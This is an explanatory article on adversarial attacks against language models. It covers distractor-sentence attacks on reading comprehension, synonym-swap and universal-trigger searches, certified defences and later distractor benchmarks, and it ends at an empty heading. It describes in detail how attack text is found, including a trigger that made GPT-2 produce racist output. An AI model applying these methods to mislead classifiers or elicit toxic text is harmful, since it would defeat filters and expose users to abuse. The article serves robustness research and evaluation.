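# Adversarial attacks on language models at EMNLP, from Jia and Liang (2017) to universal triggers (2019)

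## What an adversarial attack on text is, and why text is harder to attack than images

An adversarial attack on a language model is a deliberate search for text that the model gets wrong. The result is an adversarial example, an input chosen or altered to make the model err, usually one that would give a human reader no trouble. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, misled question-answering systems by adding one sentence to the passage they had to read. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, found short phrases that caused a chosen error on many different inputs.

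Both papers appeared at Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP), a yearly conference run by a special interest group of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). EMNLP began with 14 accepted papers and, according to the ACL's *Findings of EMNLP 2025* (2025), accepted 1,811 for the main programme of its thirtieth edition.

### The models and their tests

Most of the language models that researchers attacked between 2017 and 2019 were each trained on labelled examples of a single task and could do nothing else. A question-answering model, for example, could not judge whether a film review was favourable. (GPT-2, a general text generator that Wallace and colleagues also attacked, was an exception.) These models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. They use these numbers to compute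 a probability for each possible answer.

Sentiment classification means labeling a text as positive or negative. A review that complains of "terrible acting" should be labeled negative. A common benchmark is IMDB, a set of 50,000 film reviews, half for training and half for testing.

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), may or may not be true (neutral), or cannot be true (contradiction). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built a dataset of 570,152 such pairs, known as SNLI. They showed people a photo caption, which served as the premise, and asked for three more captions to serve as hypotheses, one definitely true of the same photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For the caption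 "Two dogs are running through a field," their instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors" (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral), and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction).

The third task is reading comprehension. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) contains 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. Each answer is a span, a stretch of words copied from the paragraph. For example, the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity", taken from a statement that precipitation falls "under gravity".

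Grading spans takes some care, since two sensible people may mark slightly different stretches of text. The usual measure is the F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. Rajpurkar and colleagues mention "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough" as a typical harmless mismatch. Suppose a system gives the shorter phrase and the longer one is the reference answer. The scoring ignores articles, which leaves two tokens in the system's answer and four in the reference, with two in common. Precision, the share of the given answer that is right, is 2/2 = 1. Recall, the share of the reference that the system found, is 2/4 = 0.5. F1 combines them:

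F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67

That is a score of 67 on a scale of 0 to 100, whereas exact match would have given zero. If a question has several reference answers, the best match counts, and a system's overall score is its average over all questions. When Jia and Liang wrote, the best system scored 84.7 and people scored 91.2, so by this measure machines seemed to read almost as well as humans.

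### Adversarial examples in images

Much of the early research on adversarial examples concerned images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that they could make a network misclassify an image by changing it in a way that a person can hardly see. They computed the change by maximising the network's error. The same change could cause an error in a second network trained on different data.

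Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a fast recipe and an explanation. To a network, an image is a long list of pixel values. The gradient shows, for each value, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the network's error. The recipe shifts every pixel by the same tiny amount, ε, in whichever direction raises the error:

change to the image = ε × sign(gradient of the error)

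In their demonstration, ε was 0.007, which matches the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. The picture, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints, still looks like a panda, but the network's label changed to "gibbon".

The attack works because an image has a great many pixels, and small changes to each add up. In a model that multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and sums the results, the attack, which changes each input by ε, moves the output by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. With ε at 0.007 and m at 0.1 (an invented figure), a hundred inputs move the output by 0.07 and a hundred thousand move it by 70, though no single input has changed more than before. Goodfellow and colleagues also found a partial remedy, adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples as well as ordinary ones. On handwritten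 digits, it cut one network's error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%.

### Two obstacles in text

This method does not carry over directly to language, because it needs inputs that can change by a tiny amount, and tokens cannot. A pixel can go from 0.500 to 0.507, but there is no word 0.7% of the way from "film" to "movie". An attacker could slightly change a token's embedding, which is a list of numbers, but the result would almost never be the embedding of a real token, so the attacker would have no text to enter.

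Text is also harder to attack because a change to even one word is visible to readers and may alter what the sentence means, whereas a photograph of a panda still shows a panda after noise is spread over it. Jia and Liang give the example of "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881", which share most of their words but report different events. An image classifier that switches labels because of invisible noise is oversensitive. Jia and Liang use the term overstability for the opposite fault, in which a reading model fails to detect that a small change in wording has changed the meaning, and so treats two sentences like these as interchangeable.

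Text was still harder to attack than images six years after the Jia and Liang paper. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) found that automated text attacks were too weak to uncover adversarial inputs known to exist, while altered images easily made chatbots that accept pictures produce harmful output.

### Swapping words for near-synonyms

In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) tried to preserve meaning by replacing words in film reviews and SNLI hypotheses with near-synonyms until the model's label changed. Their program picks a word at random, skipping articles and prepositions, and finds its eight nearest neighbours in a set of embeddings adjusted to place synonyms close together. It drops neighbours beyond a fixed distance and uses a separate language model to keep the four that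 best fit the surrounding words. It then inserts whichever of the four most raises the probability of the wrong label.

The program combines swaps using a genetic algorithm, a search loosely based on natural selection. It starts with 60 altered copies of the text and scores each by the probability the model assigns to the wrong label. It then mixes pairs of copies word by word, favouring those with high scores, and makes one further swap in each result. It repeats this process for up to 20 generations. An attack that needs to change more than 20% of a review, or 25% of a hypothesis, counts as a failure.

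On 1,000 reviews that the model had classified correctly, the attack succeeded 97% of the time and changed 14.7% of the words on average. Greedy swapping without the genetic algorithm succeeded 52% of the time. On 500 SNLI pairs, the attack succeeded 70% of the time, even though hypotheses average nine words and the limit therefore allowed only about two swaps. In one review, the attack changed "terrible" to "horrific" or "horrifying", "considered" to "regarded" and "kids" to "youngsters", and the model's prediction changed from "negative" with 78.0% confidence to "positive" with 59.8% confidence.

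Twenty volunteers labelled 100 of the altered reviews, and 92.3% of their responses matched the original sentiment. This is fairly good evidence that the reviews kept their meaning, though Alzantot and colleagues don't report how often volunteers agree on unaltered reviews, and they didn't run this test on the SNLI swaps. The volunteers also rated how similar the two versions were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23, so they did notice the edits.

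Adversarial training, a defense borrowed from work on images, did not help. Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 adversarial reviews to the training set and trained a new model, which classified nearly all of them correctly but was just as easy to attack with new ones. A thousand examples is a small number, but there is reason to doubt that more would have been enough. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan, Göksel and Liang, 2019) counted the rewrites that a similar list of word swaps allows and found 10³¹ for the median IMDB review. No training set can cover that many, and no attack can try them all, so even a failed attack is weak evidence that a model is robust.

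They therefore aimed for a certificate, a proof that no permitted combination of swaps changes the model's answer. Their method, interval bound propagation, tracks ranges of values instead of checking each rewrite. For each position in the text, it finds the lowest and highest value of each number in the embeddings of the allowed words. It then calculates the lowest and highest values that each later step of the network could produce.

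Suppose, for example, that a model computes the score 2x − y and answers "positive" when the score is above zero. The allowed words at one position give x a range of 0.2 to 0.9, and those at another give y a range of 0.1 to 0.3. The lowest possible score is 2 × 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.1, which is above zero, so no choice of allowed words can change the answer. Because the ranges also include values that match no actual word, this method can fail to certify a model that is in fact safe.

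On an ordinary network the ranges come out far too wide to prove anything, so Jia and colleagues trained networks to keep them narrow. Training normally minimises the loss, a numerical measure of error. They minimised a mixture:

(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper bound on the worst-case loss

κ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the worst case counts. The table gives the percentage of test items that a model still gets right under the genetic attack, and the percentage it provably gets right under every permitted swap. True robustness lies between the two. The IMDB model is a convolutional network, and the SNLI model is a simpler one that ignores word order.

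| Training | IMDB, under attack | IMDB, certified | SNLI, under attack | SNLI, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9 | 0.1 | 40.5 | 2.3 |
| With randomly swapped copies added | 35.2 | 0.3 | 68.5 | 7.7 |
| With interval bounds | 75.0 | 74.2 | 75.0 | 72.7 |

The gain under attack is large on long reviews and modest on short SNLI sentences, where random copies already cover a fair part of the possibilities. But accuracy on unaltered text fell from 89% to 81% for reviews and from 83% to 79% for SNLI pairs.

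The method also scaled badly. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result from interval bounds on BERT, a much deeper network, because the ranges widen exponentially with depth. The paper's own method certified 76.45% on IMDB. More fundamentally, the 2019 certificate covers only swaps from a fixed list, so it gives no guarantee against an attacker who inserts words.

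### Adding text instead of changing it

The other way to handle the problem of meaning is insertion, used in both main papers. The attacker keeps every word of the original and adds new text. Jia and Liang added a distractor sentence that could mislead a model to the end of a SQuAD paragraph. The sentence only has to avoid contradicting the right answer, which is easier to achieve and check than a faithful paraphrase. It can share as many words with the question as the attacker likes, and overstable models are weak against this kind of overlap. The average F1 score across sixteen systems fell from about 75 to 36. Wallace and colleagues added a short string of tokens, grammatical or not, to the front or end of the input.

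How practical an attack is depends partly on the attacker's access to the model. An attacker with white-box access can use the model's internals, including its gradients, which Wallace and colleagues used to find their strings. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's outputs. Alzantot and colleagues relied on confidence scores, which not every system provides, while Jia and Liang's main attack needs only the answers to a few queries.

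Attacks also differ in whether the attacker has to start again for each input. The synonym search starts again for each review, and a successful attack takes 43.5 seconds on average. A universal attack uses a single fixed change that works on many inputs. The idea came from work on images, where *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that adding the same faint pattern to natural photographs changes the network's label with high probability. In text, the universal trigger of Wallace and colleagues is a fixed string of tokens that causes a chosen error when added to many different inputs. Its attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model makes that error.

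An attack transfers when it is built on one model and also works against a different one, as Szegedy and colleagues had seen with images. Keeping a model secret therefore protects it less, because an attacker without access to its gradients can build a trigger on their own model and try it on the target. Wallace and colleagues point out that if the trigger is also universal, anyone can use it, including people who could never have found it themselves.

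### Two reasons to attack a model

Carlini and colleagues distinguish two motives for this research. One is security, since a real adversary may want to get spam or malware past a filter, and defenders need to know how. For that purpose, an attack can be complete gibberish. The access and resources it needs matter, and in some settings so does whether anyone would notice it.

The other motive is to learn how a system behaves at its worst, whether or not anyone would attack it. Wallace and colleagues had both motives, while Jia and Liang were interested in measurement. They suspected that a model could score well on SQuAD by matching keywords, since keywords usually point to the right answer, and that an average over ordinary questions would never reveal this. When an attack is used for measurement, people must still agree on the right answer after the text is changed, a condition that a spammer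 can ignore. Otherwise, the model's error is not evidence of how well it reads.

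## How one added sentence misled question-answering systems

Jia and Liang's main attack, AddSent, turns a question into a statement that looks like an answer but is about something else. They illustrate its four steps with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. A program changes what the question asks about. It swaps nouns and adjectives for antonyms, and replaces names and numbers with words that have similar embeddings. Here "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". If the program finds nothing to change, it leaves the paragraph as it was.
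2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types and chose a fake answer for each by hand. For a person's name it is "Jeff Dean", and for the ABC question it is "Central Park".
3. About 50 hand-written grammar rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
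4. Five crowdworkers separately correct the statement, which is often clumsy. Three others discard any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the right answer.

This leaves up to five approved sentences. AddSent tries each one at the end of the paragraph and keeps the one that makes the model give the worst answer. A variant called AddOneSent adds one approved sentence chosen at random, so it needs no access to the model.

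AddAny, another variant, does not require the added words to be grammatical. It starts with ten random common words and improves them one position at a time. At each position it tries 20 more common words and every word of the question, and keeps the one that most lowers the model's expected F1 score. This is the average score of all the answers the model might give, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 70% and a completely wrong one 30%. Its expected F1 is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70. A word that shifts the probabilities to 60% and 40% lowers the expected score to 60, which is progress even though the model's top answer is still right. The search stops when the top answer has no words in common with the right one. The result is gibberish full of words from the question. Finding it can take thousands of queries and requires access to the model's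 probabilities.

### Effects on models and on people

Jia and Liang tested the attacks on 1,000 SQuAD questions. AddSent lowered the mean F1 of sixteen models from 75.4 to 36.4. They had not used twelve of those models when designing the attack. AddOneSent lowered the mean to 46.6. They ran the slower word searches on only four models, two versions each of BiDAF and Match-LSTM.

| Attack | Added text | Mean F1, four models |
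|---|---|---|
| None | None | 75.7 |
| AddCommon | Ten common words, chosen by search | 46.1 |
| AddOneSent | A random approved sentence | 43.4 |
| AddSent | The worst of up to five approved sentences | 31.3 |
| AddAny | Ten common or question words, chosen by search | 6.7 |

Crowdworkers answered the same questions, three to a question, and the majority answer counted. They scored 92.6 on the original paragraphs, 79.5 under AddSent and 89.2 under AddOneSent. AddOneSent is the fairer comparison because it gives people a single try, while AddSent keeps the worst result of up to five and so counts ordinary mistakes as successful attacks. If a group of workers got 5% of questions wrong whatever the added sentence was, the chance of at least one error in five independent tries would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Under AddOneSent, people lost 3.4 points, while the sixteen models lost about 29.

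Among questions that the four models first answered correctly and then got wrong under AddSent, 96.6% of the wrong answers came from the added sentence, compared with 27.3% for people. Jia and Liang read 100 of the cases that misled one model and found only one added sentence that could pass as a real answer to the question. In that case, the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", which left the meaning much the same.

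### Overstability and transfer

Jia and Liang blame these failures on overstability. Changing "ABC" to "NBC" made too little difference to the models when most other words still matched the question. In one case, the question was how Kenya curbs corruption, the added sentence was "Tanzania is curbing corruption", and the model answered "corruption".

The pattern of successes fits this explanation. The stronger version of BiDAF did better when the original paragraph also matched the question closely. Of the questions it still got right under AddSent, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it got wrong. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of its successes but only 11.8% of its failures. Changing one word removes more of the resemblance when the question is short. Overlap is only part of the explanation, though, since AddCommon cut scores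 heavily without deliberately using any words from the question.

Overstability also helps explain why AddSent's examples transferred well between models. When Jia and Liang built them against a BiDAF model and tested them on Match-LSTM, or the reverse, F1 scores were between 32.7 and 40.3. These examples lowered scores more than random approved sentences did, so a sentence that fooled one model was more likely to fool another. AddAny's word strings reduced the score of the model they were built for almost to zero, but scores on the other system were between 48.8 and 60.9. This is probably because AddSent chooses among a few sentences that all exploit a weakness the models share, whereas AddAny adjusts every word to one model's probabilities.

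### Does training on distractor sentences help?

An obvious remedy is adversarial training. Jia and Liang ran the first three steps of AddSent on the whole training set, skipping the crowdworkers to save money, and trained BiDAF from scratch on both the original and altered examples. They tested it on AddSent and on a modified version that used different fake answers (such as "Charles Babbage" in place of "Jeff Dean") and put the distractor sentence at the start of the paragraph.

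| Test | F1, ordinary training | F1, with distractor sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered paragraphs | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Modified AddSent | 34.3 | 39.2 |

The retrained model did nearly as badly as before when Jia and Liang changed the fake answers and the position of the added sentence. They concluded that it had probably learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers. Because they changed both at once, the test cannot show how much each shortcut contributed.

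The original models may have failed only because the data was unfamiliar. Ordinary SQuAD paragraphs do little to teach a model to check whether a sentence that matches most of a question matches all of it. To investigate this, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed training a model further on a small number of the difficult examples, then testing it again on both difficult and ordinary ones. If it now does well on both, the original training data probably lacked variety. If nothing changes, the weakness probably lies in the model itself. If the model improves on the difficult examples but gets worse on ordinary ones, it may have learned something peculiar to the difficult set.

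The method produced clear results for some tests of natural language inference. Adding "and true is true" to the hypothesis had caused one model to make errors, but training on 100 examples closed over 90% of the gap with no loss on ordinary pairs. Misspelled words remained difficult regardless of the number of training examples. On the AddSent data, 400 examples closed more than 60% of BiDAF's gap, but its score on ordinary SQuAD questions fell by 7%. QANet showed the same trend. Liu and colleagues suspected that the models had exploited the distractor sentence's fixed position at the end. That would explain the loss, because a model that learns to avoid the last sentence will miss ordinary answers found there.

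So unfamiliar data accounts for part of the failure, in that a little exposure raises the score. But neither experiment produced a model that had clearly learned to compare the whole question with the whole sentence, the skill AddSent was meant to test.

### Irrelevant text and newer models

Later researchers tested general language models that write their own answers, rather than systems that pick out a span of text. An early example is GSM-IC, a 2023 set of school maths problems with irrelevant information added. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, recall that the additions substantially reduced the accuracy of the models of that time, which are now long out of date.

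In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) attacked reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Their method, CatAttack, used one language model to add text to maths problems and a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3, to try to solve them. Of 1,618 problems that V3 had solved unaltered, CatAttack found misleading versions of 574, and 114 of these also misled the stronger DeepSeek R1. People then checked the problems that had misled R1 and found that only 60% had kept their original meaning. From the successful attacks, Rajeev and colleagues took three additions that fit any problem: advice about saving money, a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question suggesting a wrong number as the answer.

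They tried these on 225 problems and reported that R1's error rate tripled from 1.5% to 4.5%, or from three or four problems to about ten. The 4.5% figure counts a problem as a failure if any of the three additions led to a wrong answer, which is the same difficulty as with people under AddSent. If 1.5% is the error rate for a single attempt, three attempts with nothing added could produce at least one error on up to 3 × 1.5% = 4.5% of problems. The combined figure is therefore weak evidence that the added text had any effect.

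The paper's best-known claim, made in its abstract, is that the cat remark more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. The results for each addition do not support this. If they follow the order in which the paper lists the additions, the remark left R1's error rate unchanged (1.0 times the usual rate) and raised that of a smaller model trained on R1's outputs to 1.24 times the usual rate. The advice and the suggestive question raised R1's rate to 1.7 and 2.0 times. SafetyNews, a trade site, reports increases of up to 700% on some models in the version presented at the COLM 2025 conference.

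Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed 10,000 tokens of meaningless, made-up words before questions from four benchmarks, with step-by-step reasoning switched off where possible. The accuracy of GPT-5.5, the newest OpenAI model they tested, changed by at most 0.9 points on any benchmark. More capable models have come out since, so the best systems may now be even less affected.

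An average can hide changes that cancel out, however. If a model becomes 20 points more likely to answer one question correctly and 20 points less likely to answer another, its average does not move. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measured instability, the average size of the change regardless of direction:

instability = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δ_N|) / N

Δ is the change in accuracy on one question, estimated from repeated attempts, and N is the number of questions. Corrected for random variation between attempts, GPT-5.5's instability ranged from 1.4 to 4.9 points across benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, the earlier GPT-5.4's average accuracy fell by only 2.1 points, but its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by 26.2 points. For GPT-5.5, accuracy on that tenth fell by 10.0 points.

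The affected questions differed from model to model, and on MMLU-Pro the average correlation between models was zero. AddSent's examples, by contrast, transferred between models. Meaningless text seems to affect each model differently, while a sentence resembling the question exploits something that models have in common.

Islam and colleagues tested sixteen open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on a four-step chain of "if X then Y" rules mixed with irrelevant rules. Most models' accuracy stayed steady with up to 32 irrelevant rules. The exceptions included Llama 3.1 8B, which fell to 90% with 32, and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, which fell to 65% with 64. Each figure comes from only 20 trials. The irrelevant rules shared no terms with the useful ones, so this is a much easier test than AddSent.

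### Text that resembles the evidence

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) presents *NoisyBench*, a set of eleven tests that compares the effects of unrelated text and material written to look relevant. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 77.8 with nothing added, 70.8 with random documents and 48.0 with the misleading material. These are harmonic means, which give extra weight to low scores. The ordinary averages are 80.2, 74.2 and 57.0, which is still a large drop.

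The damage varied greatly by task. Gemini's score fell from 84.0 to 33.0 on MultihopRAG, where the model must combine facts from several documents, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on AIME25, a set of competition maths problems. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026), which introduces the benchmark *CogLoadBench*, gives a possible reason. It found that extra examples hurt performance on analogies more than on maths problems. In an analogy, each extra example suggests a competing rule, whereas in maths it is mostly irrelevant text that the model has to ignore.

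Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, offer a mathematical account of why close resemblance matters. In their simplified model, each piece of text receives a relevance score, and the evidence gets too little weight if even one distractor scores too high. Suppose each of N independent distractors stays below the dangerous level with probability p. The chance that all of them do is pᴺ, which limits accuracy:

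accuracy ≤ a + (1 − a) × pᴺ

Here a is the model's highest possible accuracy when the evidence gets too little weight. With p = 0.99, N = 100 and a = 0.25, pᴺ is about 0.37 and accuracy cannot exceed about 53%. N counts only distractors that could realistically compete with the evidence, so a few close imitations can matter more than pages of unrelated prose. In their experiment on three models, which kept the text length fixed, decoys in the same format as the evidence caused the largest drop of any type they tried. A real network has many layers and many such scores, so the formula illustrates a mechanism and does not predict any particular model's accuracy.

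Choosing the distractor to suit the model still makes a difference, as it did between AddOneSent and AddSent. *EXCISE* (2026), a study of distracting sentences in medical exam questions, compared random sentences with selected ones on two models. Selecting which wrong option the sentence favoured lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 6.1 points, and selecting the wording lowered it by a further amount in the same range. The sentences changed the answer most often when the model's choice between the right option and the one they favoured was already close.

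Lee and colleagues also returned to training as a remedy, using Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model that averaged 24.6 on the tests with misleading material. Training it to imitate worked examples that contained distractors lowered the average to 16.7. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own successful attempts, raised the average to 31.5 when it rewarded only right answers, and to 33.4 when it also rewarded identifying the useful information. The training data came from different sources than the tests, which makes a shortcut like BiDAF's less likely, but the gain is modest.

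Some larger models already cope well with related distractors, at least in formal logic. In *QMFOL*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models sets of rules and asked whether a conclusion was true, false or unknown. Their distractor rules share terms with the useful rules but provably do not change the answer to any possible question. This proof is a stricter version of the check that crowdworkers made for AddSent. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

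| Model | Step-by-step reasoning | No distractor rules | 20 distractor rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | On | 99.7 | 98.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | On | 98.1 | 96.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Off | 68.1 | 54.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | On | 92.4 | 89.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Off | 87.7 | 66.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | On | 85.9 | 76.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 76.7 | 50.4 |

For both models that Zheng and colleagues tested with and without reasoning, reasoning removed most of the loss. In Lee and colleagues' tests, however, accuracy fell as models wrote longer chains of reasoning, which may be partly because models write more when a question is hard for them. The tasks also differ. In the logic problems, a model can work out from the rules alone which ones matter, while a model reading retrieved documents often has to judge which of two plausible passages to believe.

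## How one short phrase caused errors on many inputs

AddSent needs a new sentence for every question, while a universal trigger should work on any input. Wallace and colleagues wrote this aim as a formula:

best trigger = argmin over t of E[ L(ỹ, f(t; x)) ]

Here x is an input from the dataset, t is the trigger, and "t; x" is the trigger joined to that input. The model is f, and ỹ is the prediction the attacker wants. L is the loss, which is low when the model gives ỹ a high probability. For a classifier, it is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. E means the average over the dataset, and argmin picks the t that makes the average loss smallest. To get positive reviews labelled negative, for example, the attacker collects positive reviews and looks for the trigger that most increases the probability of "negative" across all of them.

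### How the search works

A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word triggers, far too many to try. Wallace and colleagues used a shortcut from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which attacked a news classifier that reads text one character at a time. In one story, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the classifier's label from "World" (57% confidence) to "Sci/Tech" (95%). To find such a change, *HotFlip* runs the model once, calculates one gradient, and uses it to estimate the effect of every possible swap.

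HotFlip makes separate changes to each text and tries to raise the loss on the right label. Wallace and colleagues lowered the loss on a target label instead, and averaged the gradient over a batch of inputs so that a swap would suit all of them. If e is the embedding of the current trigger token and e′ that of a candidate replacement, then:

estimated change in loss = (e′ − e) · gradient

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The best candidate has the most negative score. Suppose a sentiment model represents each word with two numbers, the current trigger word is "the" with e = (0, 0), and the average gradient over some positive reviews is (2, −1).

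| Candidate | e′ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 × 2 + 0 × (−1) = 2 |
| B | (−1, 1) | −1 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = −3 |
| C | (0, 2) | 0 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = −2 |

B has the largest estimated fall in loss. But the estimate assumes that the loss changes in a straight line, which is reliable only for small steps, and replacing a whole word is a large step. Suppose the batch has two reviews, to which the model gives a 10% and a 20% probability of being negative. The average loss is (2.30 + 1.61) / 2 = 1.96. Loss cannot go below zero, so a fall of 3 is impossible.

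The program therefore uses the scores only to make a shortlist, then runs the model with each shortlisted word to find the true loss. If B raises the two probabilities to 20% and 40%, the average loss becomes 1.26. If C raises them to 60% and 30%, the average loss becomes 0.86, so the program chooses C despite its worse score.

The search starts from a filler such as "the the the" and repeatedly updates the positions from left to right on new batches. The shortlist had 20 candidates for sentiment and SQuAD, 40 for SNLI and 100 for GPT-2. A beam search keeps several versions of the trigger at each step, not only the best, because the best word for the first position may combine badly with every candidate for the second. Keeping five versions helped a lot on SQuAD but made little difference in classification. Random restarts ended with similar losses, so many different triggers probably work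 about equally well.

### Sentiment and inference

For sentiment, Wallace and colleagues used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of sentences from film reviews. They barred the search from using sentiment words, since a word like "awful" would be expected to make a review look negative. Adding the three words "zoning tapping fiennes" cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Another three-word trigger, "comedy comedy blutarsky", cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers lowered accuracy more, with accuracy on positive reviews falling from 46% with one added word to 13% with ten.

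Ebrahimi and colleagues had also attacked a word-level model on SST, but they replaced words under strict rules meant to preserve the meaning. They found only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the sentences the model had classified correctly. An attack that adds words doesn't have to follow those rules.

Later experiments produced even larger drops. In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023), a five-token trigger cut the accuracy of DistilBERT, a small transformer model, from 89.2% to 2.4% on positive reviews. *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (Le, Park and Lee, 2020) cut a classifier's accuracy below 3% with two tokens. Three attacks that tailor their changes to each sentence left accuracy between 26% and 92% under the same two-token limit.

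Some of this extra damage probably comes from allowing sentiment words. One of Le and colleagues' example triggers is "charming", placed in front of a complaint about a film. When they discarded altered texts whose meaning had changed too much by an automatic measure, accuracy under the trigger attack was 28% to 30%. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also allowed sentiment words, and its version of the gradient search cut accuracy on positive SST reviews from 91.0% to 8.6%. Adding "bad bad bad" without any search produced nearly two-thirds of that drop, cutting accuracy to 37.8%.

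On SNLI, Wallace and colleagues caused errors on many pairs by adding one word to the start of the hypothesis, without changing the premise. They chose the words using the gradients of two models, ESIM and Decomposable Attention (DA). Their third model, used only for testing, was a version of DA with ELMo embeddings, which represent a word differently depending on its context. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each model classified correctly.

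| True label | Added word | ESIM | DA | DA with ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | None | 89.49 | 89.46 | 90.88 |
| Entailment | nobody | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Neutral | None | 84.62 | 79.71 | 83.04 |
| Neutral | nobody | 0.53 | 8.45 | 13.61 |
| Contradiction | None | 86.31 | 84.80 | 85.17 |
| Contradiction | joyously | 73.31 | 70.93 | 60.67 |

With "nobody" added, DA labelled 99.43% of the entailment pairs as contradictions. The attack worked far less well on true contradictions, where the five most effective words lowered accuracy by an average of 8 to 19 points, depending on the model.

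### Question answering

For SQuAD, Wallace and colleagues picked a false answer for each of four question types, such as "new york" for "where" questions and a violent phrase for "why" questions. They then searched for words to put around that answer and added the whole string to the front of the paragraph. An attack counted as a success only if the model gave exactly the false answer. They built the triggers using BiDAF, which Jia and Liang had also attacked, and also tested them on other models. The table gives success rates in per cent.

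| Question type | False answer alone, BiDAF | Full trigger, BiDAF | Full trigger, QANet | Full trigger, BiDAF with ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6 | 31.6 | 14.2 | 49.7 |
| Who | 13.8 | 48.3 | 21.9 | 4.2 |
| When | 28.6 | 44.0 | 20.8 | 31.4 |
| Where | 16.9 | 46.7 | 9.4 | 5.9 |

The 72% success rate for "why" questions that Wallace and colleagues cite in their abstract comes from a shortened trigger on the ELMo version. They removed tokens from the BiDAF trigger, querying the ELMo model to find which removals helped, and reached 72.9%. The figure therefore includes some tuning to the ELMo model, and it is based on 155 questions. On BiDAF itself, removing any token made the trigger weaker.

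The words around the false answer mattered more than the answer. Replacing "new york" with "los angeles" and changing nothing else raised the success rate from 46.7% to 49.2%. A different violent phrase in the "why" trigger raised its success rate from 31.6% to 44.5%, though a new name in the "who" trigger lowered its rate from 48.3% to 40.8%. Someone with such a trigger could therefore insert their own answer without repeating the search.

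### Text generation

GPT-2 continues whatever text it receives, so no single sentence would be a natural continuation of every input. Wallace and colleagues therefore targeted a type of content. They wrote thirty racist statements and searched for a trigger that made those statements more probable, which produced a nonsensical string of six tokens. With this trigger, they judged 63 of 100 samples from the smallest GPT-2 model (117 million parameters) explicitly racist, and 58 of 100 from a version with 345 million parameters. With samples this small, the difference could easily be chance.

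The trigger includes a word for a racial group, but that word alone doesn't seem to explain these outputs. When Wallace and colleagues used only that word, just 2% of 100 samples were explicitly racist. The model also still produced abusive text when names of other groups replaced the word in the trigger.

These counts come from samples in which the trigger was the entire input. The only evidence that it also works in front of a user's own words is a few printed examples, so this experiment, unlike the tests on SNLI and SQuAD, did not measure how universal the trigger is. The researchers also labeled the samples themselves and acknowledge that their judgments are highly subjective.

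### Word-label correlations in SNLI

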